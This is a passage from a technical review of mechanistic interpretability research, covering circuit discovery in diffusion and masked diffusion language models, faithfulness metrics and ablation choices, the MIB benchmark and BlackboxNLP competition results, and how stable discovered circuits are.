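The main alternative is co-activation, which needs no graph and picks features that tend to be active at the same time as the red feature. The graph produced the requested colour more often, but the difference of 5.4 percentage points isn't statistically significant. Its advantage seems to be that it does less damage, since it destroyed the object in about 33 of 240 images, compared with 52 for co-activation.

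However, 30 of those 33 images came from a single caption, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where the graph's choice destroyed the strawberry every time. With only eight captions in the test, such a clustered result depends heavily on which captions were included. The gap was wider on the other two models. Among images that had originally come out red, the graph's features corrected 81.9% in FLUX.1 dev, compared with 62.7% for co-activation, and 65.7% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 41.4%. Those labels came only from a vision-language model, whose labels on FLUX.1 schnell had shown a smaller difference in destroyed objects than the human annotator's.

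Graphs can also reveal features that inhibit the target. In the graph for a cat feature, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that was active on "dog" and had many negative edges. Inverting this feature on captions about dogs never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features produced one in only 1 of 36 images. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images. The joint test used different strengths from the separate tests, so the results aren't directly comparable, but ranking features by activation on "cat" would not have led researchers to try this combination.

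Each graph explains the input to one feature, often only partly. After pruning, earlier features account for 46% of the input to image features, error terms for 30% and the model's raw inputs for 12%. The rest is lost to thresholds and pruning. For text features, earlier features account for 84%. The graphs also leave out the last 3 two-stream blocks and the 38 blocks that follow, all of which help produce the image. Mazur and colleagues chose their case studies after inspecting about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so the successes don't show how often a graph leads to a useful intervention.

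### Asking questions about unfinished images

Attribution patching needs a differentiable score. For images, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) get one in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* by training a language model to answer questions about a picture from the diffusion model's activations. The language model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learned from 500,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and about 2.5 million questions and answers. At step 6 of 28, it could often describe details that were still blurred or invisible in the decoded, unfinished image.

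To find the components behind the colour of a door, they generate a red door and a blue door from the same noise and ask the reader about each one. If its answers are $a$ and $b$, the score is

$$M = \ell(a) - \ell(b) ,$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability that the reader gives to an answer. This works like a logit difference. The gradient of $M$ runs back through the reader and into the diffusion model, and Yamamoto and colleagues average it over 32 points between the two inputs, much as EAP-IG does. Because the reader works directly on activations from step 6, the gradient passes through only one denoising step. Starting from the finished picture would mean passing it back through all the later steps, which can make it unstable.

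They scored 1,375 components for five attributes, then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked ones at every step with their outputs from the other image. A language model judged whether the attribute had switched. The comparison method used a vision-language model of similar size, which looked at the decoded image from step 6 instead of the activations:

| Components swapped | Random | Chosen with decoded image | Chosen with activations |
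|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| 8 | 8.7% | 38.8% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 58.8% | 81.2% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 86.3% |

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, because most of the 1,375 components are contributions from single attention heads. Reading the activations also did clearly better than the baseline in the middle column, which is a fairer comparison.

It is less certain that the swaps isolate an attribute. The MLP in the first block scored highly for every attribute and at all three steps examined. It works almost directly on the unfinished image, so replacing its output throughout generation may copy much of the other picture. Restoring patches in a U-Net has the same problem. The two captions differed only in the attribute, so a copied picture could look like a precise edit. A better test would use pairs of captions that differ in several ways and check that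 a swap changes only one of them.

The share of the attribution scores that attention heads contributed through text tokens fell at later steps, while the top four components' share grew. The text stream's share also fell in the FLUX graphs, which were made with a different method. Yamamoto and colleagues studied one diffusion model, trained each reader only once and didn't check the judge against human judgments.

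### Strong attention and weak evidence

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (Roy, 2025) claims to give a comprehensive circuit-level analysis of diffusion models but offers much less. Roy studied a 262-million-parameter model that generates small pictures of faces and takes no text. He names eight attention heads after functions such as edge detection and semantic understanding, based mainly on the entropy of their attention. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, so it is weak evidence of what the head does with the information.

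The interventions don't fill this gap because they ablate whole groups of layers. Roy acknowledges that testing the link between a head's specialisation and its importance would require ablating individual heads. Removing the middle layers raised the error most, by 153.8%, but this would be expected whatever the heads do, because every U-Net sends much of its information through the middle.

The study does not support any particular circuit, and its numbers are also unreliable. The abstract gives the degradation from ablations as 25.6% to 128.3%, while the results give 23.5% to 153.8%. The paper reports an effect size of 0.60 for the difference in attention entropy between synthetic and real faces, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.03. Five training runs showed no reliable difference in circuit complexity, with a ratio of 1.01 and a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.10,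 although the paper's headline claim is that real faces need more complex circuits.

Even a token that receives a lot of attention may not be necessary. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) tested this in Stable Diffusion 3 with 553 captions. In a middle layer, a head's most-attended token received about 9.5% of the attention on average. They identified this token separately for each head at each step and blocked all attention to it. CLIP-Score fell by 0.0005, too little to distinguish from no change. Blocking such tokens in three layers made no reliable difference either.

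Blocking these tokens changed the images about six times as much as blocking the same number of random tokens. The tokens therefore affect the picture but aren't needed for it to match the caption, at least as measured by CLIP-Score. Blocking five tokens per head slightly lowered a score that predicts human preferences. This is why the ablations in the two-shape study matter more than the attention maps the researchers used to find the heads.

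### Retraining a language model to fill in masks

Masked diffusion language models fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. Because their outputs are tokens, circuit discovery can again use a score based on the right answer. Some of these models began as autoregressive language models, which predict the next token from the earlier ones, so researchers can compare their circuits before and after retraining.

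Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two autoregressive models with the diffusion models trained from them, pairing Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. They used EAP-IG to find the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model, on prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly. In the diffusion models, the clean and corrupted prompts had the same masks and differed only in the visible words, so comparing them would not pick out components that respond only to masks.

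Two of the tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, depend mainly on earlier text. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) = 24. In semantic infilling, it supplies a missing phrase that must fit the words before and after it. The table gives the average layer of each set of edges, weighted by attribution, along with the approximate number of edges that the two sets share:

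| Task | Models | Shared edges of 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Qwen, Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| IOI | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | Qwen, Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
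| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves more of the old mechanism when a task depends on earlier text, and moves the computation to earlier layers when the answer must fit the whole sequence. The average layers support this better than the shared edges do. For example, Dream shares more edges with Qwen on infilling than on IOI. The number of shared edges also depends on the corrupted prompt, since using a different corrupted prompt for IOI gave about 561 shared edges.

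Countdown is the strongest case for a move to earlier layers. The infilling result is less secure because it varies in the paper's own checks. The main analysis used three denoising steps for Dream and gave an average layer of 3.8, but tests with two and four steps both gave about 10.6. An average of 10.6 would be a shift of only three layers from Qwen, less than the shift for Greater-Than.

The mechanism for IOI may also have been easy to preserve, because the diffusion model had to fill in one masked name at the end of the prompt in a single step, which is almost the same as predicting the next token. Countdown required 12 or 13 tokens that depended on one another. The retraining also changed both the data and the training objective, so the comparison can't show which caused the shift.

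The researchers tested some of the edges and components by ablation. On IOI, removing the edges shared by the two models cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of random unshared edges left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, zeroing selected components in layers 2 to 8 of a diffusion model cut accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while removing random or later components left it at 89.4%. The Countdown result is hard to interpret. The 91.2% must come from a different selection of problems, because Dream solved only 47.7% of the full set and DiffuLLaMA 32.2%. Zero ablation can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the task.

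Retraining also seems to spread the work over more components. Kong and colleagues used the logit lens on IOI and found heads in Qwen and LLaMA whose outputs pointed strongly towards particular names. The leading components in Dream were less specific. The logit lens only reads activations, so this result doesn't show that Qwen's choice of name depends on fewer heads.

Within the diffusion models, more than 70% of the selected components stayed the same from one denoising step to another during generation, and most of the variation was in the edges between them. The tracing experiments on factual recall described earlier found the same two sites in masked diffusion models as in ordinary language models. Wu and Summa cite work by Rulli and colleagues, who found that the most-attended tokens in masked diffusion language models moved during generation and that suppressing them did little harm,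 much as in Stable Diffusion 3.

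## How is a discovered circuit tested, and which methods score best?

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. On the main benchmark for such tests, EAP-IG does best on average among the standard methods. But a circuit's score depends heavily on the kind of ablation, and the methods rank differently on a network whose circuit researchers already know. A circuit can also score well while leaving out parts the model uses.

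### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three measures. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ the average that remains when researchers ablate every head outside the circuit $C$. Faithfulness is the gap between them:

$$|F(M)-F(C)| .$$

The model scored 3.56 and the circuit about 3.10, a gap of 0.46, which is where the figure of 87% comes from.

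Other studies also subtract what the model scores with everything ablated, written $F(\varnothing)$. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use

$$f = \frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)} .$$

If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the fully ablated model has −1, and a circuit has 3, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1), or 80%. Without subtracting the ablated model's score, it would be 3/4, or 75%. If removing two heads that normally lower the score of the right answer raises the circuit's logit difference to 5.5, its faithfulness becomes 6.5/5, or 130%. The smaller circuit outperforms the model on the task but is a less accurate account of how the model does it.

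Completeness guards against a different omission. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism that work as an OR gate, a circuit with only one copy would be perfectly faithful. To expose it, ablate that copy in both the circuit and the full model, and only the circuit will fail. A complete circuit should therefore have a small value of

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

for every set of components $K$ in the circuit, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ ablated".

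In the IOI task, ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, smaller than that of the circuit they proposed, so it scored better on faithfulness. But removing random sets of heads, or whole groups of heads, showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

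Checking every subset $K$ of the 26 heads is impractical because there are about 67 million. In the hardest test, Wang and colleagues deliberately searched for damaging subsets, and their preferred circuit did about as badly as the simple one, although it is better supported overall.

Minimality means that every component is needed. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

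is large. The set $K$ is there because a component with a substitute looks useless until the substitute is gone. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, in the sense that removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference. That is a low bar, especially as the researchers could pick a favourable $K$ for each head.

### How the ablation changes the score

Researchers who test a circuit by ablating everything outside it must still decide how to do the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including what value to substitute, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to treat token positions separately. They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same choices.

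They then rescored the IOI circuit. The original 87% came from replacing nodes with averages at specific token positions.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use corrupted values instead of averages | Lower (for edges, not statistically significant) |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
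| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single prompts | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by edges and token positions, so ablating edges at those positions should be the fairest test. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

The order of averaging and dividing, shown in the last row of the table, can largely determine the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, while averaging the per-prompt percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, scores varied widely, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

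A task about athletes shows how much the substituted value can matter. Pythia-2.8B has to name the sport that a player plays, out of three. With everything replaced by averages, it is right about a third of the time, as if guessing. With corrupted values it is never right, because the corrupted prompt always names a player of a different sport and pushes the model towards that sport. The published circuit also scored 0% with corrupted values. (Its discoverers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not the whole circuit, so this doesn't refute them.)

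Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a faithful IOI circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Mean ablation keeps that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but a faithfulness percentage means little unless the ablation is described.

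For this reason, Seth and colleagues built their toolkit to report six diagnostics instead of one score. They also credit Miller and colleagues with showing that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. That may well be true, but Miller and colleagues' study doesn't report such a reversal.

### Testing the explanation as well as the parts

A faithful circuit contains components that matter, but the researcher may still have misunderstood what they do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests the researcher's explanation too. Any claim about what a component does implies that some of its activations are interchangeable. For example, if a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation on 8 with its activation on 4 should not change the model's behaviour. The researcher replaces activations inside and outside the circuit with activations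 from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

One hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on only the position of the repeated name. If so, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt that has different names in the same positions should leave the logit difference roughly unchanged. The hypothesis would probably fail this test, since reversing the name signal alone roughly halved the logit difference, but a researcher who had measured only faithfulness could have believed it.

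Redwood Research applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. Larger cases are hard because the full procedure treats every path from input to output separately. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through any one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP block or around it. This gives 26 options per layer and about 95 quadrillion paths, before counting token positions.

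A vague hypothesis also passes easily. If it treats no two activations as equivalent, it permits no swaps, so the test can't change the model's behaviour. A pass is stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many swaps.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns three requirements into formal statistical tests: the circuit should perform the task about as well as the model, contain all the information critical to the task, and be as small as possible. Some versions of the tests compare the circuit with random circuits, which provides a baseline for its faithfulness score.

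Suppose the null hypothesis is that a circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. If the circuit beats all 50 in a random sample, we can reject the hypothesis, because the chance of that happening under it is at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If the circuit beats only 47, we can't, because the chance of doing at least that well could be as high as 25%. The conclusion depends on which random circuits are in the sample. Most random circuits also don't work, so a circuit can beat them without being very faithful.

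*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six circuits from earlier research. The docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but there was considerable room for improvement overall. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### Networks with a known circuit

These tests all have to compare a circuit with the model's behaviour, because nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model. Tracr transformers avoid this problem because they are compiled from known programs. One such program outputs, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

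Miller and colleagues found that ACDC scored poorly on Tracr with corrupted values because the answer key assumed zero ablation. In the program above, one edge from the input to an attention head carries only each token's position. The answer key included this edge because zeroing it destroys the position. But positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so putting a corrupted value on the edge changes nothing, and ACDC correctly removed it.

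When the ground-truth circuits were defined for ablation with corrupted values, ACDC recovered both perfectly, as did versions of subnetwork probing and head importance that scored edges instead of nodes. The correct circuit therefore depends on the type of ablation, even for a compiled program. The perfect scores are weak evidence of how these methods perform on larger networks, since this transformer has two layers with one head each, and half of its components do nothing.

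InterpBench, from 2024, provides networks trained to contain a chosen circuit. Their weights should look more like an ordinary model's because they come from training. Mueller and colleagues used the same method to train a six-layer transformer with a simplified IOI circuit, which took 70 hours on one high-end GPU. Their benchmark includes this transformer alongside ordinary language models.

### A common benchmark

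The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes the prompts, their corrupted versions and the scoring so that researchers can compare methods directly. Its circuit track has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic (addition and subtraction), multiple-choice questions about colours whose answers are in the prompt, and multiple-choice school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), though MIB does not test every model on every task.

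Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 50%. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and methods score well by finding components that help the model answer correctly. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 100%. It increases whether a circuit does better or worse than the model, so 0 is ideal. CMD is the better choice for explaining the model.

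Small circuits have little effect on either score. Half the area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges, where the benchmark draws a straight line up to the full model. Circuits that recovered nothing until they included every edge would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the same as random circuits scored on GPT-2 small. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges (about 320 edges in GPT-2 small) contribute only 1% of the area. A method could recover nothing at 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards and still have a CMD of about 0.014.

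The table gives the CMD for some of the combinations. Its second column shows how well each method ranked the edges of the trained IOI network. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Easy science, Llama | Hard science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
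| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | | |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Learned edge masks | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | | |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

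Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is the best method on average across both scores. A version that blends activations inside the network instead of token embeddings is competitive on CMD but slower. Information flow routes, which compare components' outputs and inputs without intervening, do much worse and are no better than random on the hard science questions. Neurons are at a disadvantage because the benchmark counts each one as a share of all its component's outgoing edges.

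Exact patching scored best on GPT-2 but did poorly on Qwen, although it measures the effects that gradient methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer prompts because it was slow. It also tests each edge alone, a known drawback. Learned masks account for many edges together, but they weren't the best method either.

The methods rank differently when scored against the known circuit. Plain EAP does slightly better than EAP-IG, and information flow routes do as well as EAP-IG despite their poor CMD. Exact patching does worse than guessing. One small network with one circuit is weak evidence, but it suggests that how closely a discovered circuit matches the model's behaviour only partly indicates whether it contains the right edges.

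The benchmark evaluates circuits with corrupted values, and on the language models EAP does better when its search uses them too. On IOI in GPT-2, its CMD is 0.03 with corrupted values and 0.29 with averages. On the known circuit, averages do slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73. At least part of the advantage of corrupted values on the language models therefore comes from searching under the same conditions as the test.

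CPR has the problem shown in the invented example, on a larger scale. EAP-IG's CPR for IOI in Gemma is 3.20, so on average its circuits favour the right name about three times as strongly as the full model does. They are good collections of components that favour the right answer, but they can't be good descriptions of Gemma, which also contains components that work against that answer.

### Do combinations of methods score higher?

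In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models ran a competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their strongest entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning, which started from the EAP-IG scores.

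Nikankin and colleagues improved the step that turns scores into a circuit. An edge could help on some samples of prompts and hurt on others, so they repeated the scoring on resampled data and dropped edges whose scores did not have a consistent sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and chose the final set by solving an optimisation problem instead of adding edges greedily. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output.

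Arad and colleagues compare the entries, which they scored on a private test set, with baseline figures that match those Mueller and colleagues give for the public one. The following table uses the baselines' private-test figures instead. It shows CPR on IOI:

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.89 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 2.04 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.39 | 1.20 | | |
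| Four methods averaged | 2.43 | 1.88 | | |
| Unstable edges removed | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 |
| Whole paths scored | 2.24 | 0.35 | | |

Averaging several methods gives a higher CPR on both models, though its lead over exact patching on GPT-2 is small. Removing unstable edges raises the score on Llama and makes almost no difference on the other three models. The gain on Llama may not come from this filtering, because Nikankin and colleagues' entry also included their other two changes. Scoring whole paths works well on GPT-2 but hardly better than random on Qwen.

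These gains are all in CPR, where any score above 1 exceeds a perfect match. On CMD, none of the three entries in the table beat the best existing method on IOI, where there was little room to improve. CMD results elsewhere were mixed. On the colour questions, averaging lowered Qwen's CMD to 0.04, slightly better than the best baseline, but Nikankin and colleagues' method gave Llama a CMD of 0.45, far worse than EAP's 0.12.

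Arad and colleagues say there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the score. They didn't compare running times. The teams also left many combinations untested. For example, the averaged method has no results on the two larger models.

### Finding a variable instead of a circuit

The benchmark's other track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable. For addition, the variable might be whether a 1 is carried, which happens in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a method has found the features that represent the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

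Distributed alignment search, which uses the expected results of swaps to learn directions in activation space, was the best baseline. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single entries of the activation vector. For example, when the methods were tested on how Gemma represents the position of the right answer in multiple-choice colour questions, distributed alignment search averaged 77% across layers, single entries 63% and sparse autoencoder features 51%. Circuits built from learned features may therefore capture the model's variables poorly, even when a person can label the features.

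No method found the carry variable reliably. Results were at chance on Gemma, and the best average on Llama was 54%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable. That would fit the addition graphs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which showed two parallel paths instead of carrying. Alternatively, the carry may exist in a form that these methods can't detect.

One team entered this track of the competition and improved on distributed alignment search by adding nonlinear functions during training. In tests of Llama on facts about cities, scores rose from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language.

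Arad and colleagues are cautious about the improvement, because a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. Probes have a similar weakness. A simpler version of the method, less able to fit a variable that isn't there, scored about as well, which is mildly reassuring. A stronger check would be to run both versions on a network that lacks the variable and see whether they still appear to find it.

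## Would a second search find the same circuit?

A second search often would not find the same circuit. On the same model and task, it can return a noticeably different one if it uses different prompts, different settings or another discovery method. More data and better algorithms should reduce these differences but may not remove them, because a model may handle some prompts differently from others, and several circuits can pass the same tests.

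The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} .$$

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges found in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

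### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They ran EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To imitate collecting new data, they drew 100 sets of prompts at random from the original set, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and compared the resulting circuits. They also tried new prompts of the same kind, and reworded prompts.

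| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, resampled | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

With an index of 0.56, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges.

Resampling old prompts changes the circuit more than using new ones, which seems odd. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts, but the searches probably differed in other ways too. For IOI in the base Llama model, circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the model 66% of the time, compared with only 15% for circuits from new prompts. A gap that large suggests the circuits differed in quality, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the others.

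Some of the circuits were also tiny. Those in the instruction-tuned Llama had between 3 and 33 edges across the settings tested. Two six-edge circuits that differ by a single edge share five of seven distinct edges, so their index is only 0.71. The GPT-2 circuit for subject–verb agreement scored a perfect 1.00 under resampling, but it appears to have had only one edge.

To see how much of the instability comes from approximation, Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Exact patching has no estimation error, so the variation under exact patching reflects real differences between prompts.

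The average can be reliable despite that variation. If an edge has a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 0.05. But many edges near the cutoff have similar averages, so small changes determine which ones the search keeps. Using more prompts should therefore help.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task that they resampled, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 reaches 0.8.

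### Edges that survive every setting

Changing the settings can have a larger effect than changing the prompts. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, two configurations of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. One configuration summed the scores and replaced activations with averages, while the other took the median score and replaced activations with corrupted values. Because the circuits differed in size, the index could not have exceeded 0.36 (10/28) even if one had contained the other.

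Results were more encouraging when Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Across the 330 circuits they collected, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared, so the searches selected edges from the same small part of the network. The circuits differed much more within that part, and only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of them. The most common edge runs from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output. This is consistent with the hand-made circuit, in which late MLP blocks raise the scores of larger numbers.

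*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) uses recurrence across pruning settings to decide which edges to trust. It prunes the attribution graph for one prompt under several settings and gives each edge a score $s(e)$, the share of settings in which the edge survives. Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Other edges that survive in at least half the settings are "contingent", and the rest count as noise.

Parekh varies the thresholds for nodes and edges in opposite directions, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many edges, and another does the reverse. If both thresholds became stricter together, the core would be identical to the strictest circuit.

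With nine such settings, circuits pruned from the same graph had an average index of only 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. The core was about one-fortieth the size of all the circuits combined, but it held 81% of the graph's total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Parekh also copied activations into the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as patching the nodes of all the circuits did. Patching the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far.

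Recurrence is still only a rough guide to importance. In a version with three settings, an edge's score had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of ablating it. On 37 of 50 prompts in Gemma, the core held more weight than an equal number of edges drawn at random from the combined circuits, a modest result for edges meant to be the most robust. CIRCUS also varies only the pruning thresholds, so an edge could survive all nine settings and disappear when someone rewords the prompt, or it could reflect a transcoder error shared by every setting.

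### Two methods, one task

Conmy and colleagues had noticed that ACDC's results depended on the order in which it visited attention heads. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, shuffled this order within each layer for IOI in GPT-2 small and kept the threshold fixed. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them, so about half of a typical circuit depended on the order.

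Li and Subramani changed the search method, comparing EAP-IG with RelP on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. They used five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of its examples.

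EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so on this measure the choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. (Two random selections of a tenth of the components would have an index of about 0.05, so the methods do agree on something.)

Much of this comes from a bias toward MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG's circuits were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks, so any two circuits made up of 23 MLP blocks must share at least 20 of them, which gives an index of at least 0.77 whatever the tasks are. The two methods also measured slightly different effects. RelP used coefficients from the corrupted run, as for a restoring patch, while EAP-IG averaged gradients between the corrupted and clean runs.

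Li and Subramani then asked whether circuits recur across a task's examples and whether they are specific to that task. They measured recurrence by how much of each example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. To test specificity, they ablated circuits and measured accuracy on 200 new examples per task.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that recurs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
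| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next, but they aren't specific to their task, since ablating another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Few neurons recur across examples, but neuron circuits are task-specific, except in IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tested only on Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neurons.

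In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. The model appears to need these components for nearly everything it does, including addition. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse may be a strength, because operations that work in many contexts could help a model generalise.

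A circuit of this kind is therefore poor evidence that a model has a separate part for a task, even if it passes the usual tests. Addition came closest to having a separate part. Ablating only the components that other tasks' circuits lacked reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

### One circuit for two jobs

A search returns one circuit for whatever prompts it receives, even if the model handles them in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by deliberately mixing tasks. In one experiment, half the prompts were additions such as "10 + 50 =". The rest were entity-binding questions. One of these puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, then leaves the model to finish a sentence about what box D contains. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges:

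| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
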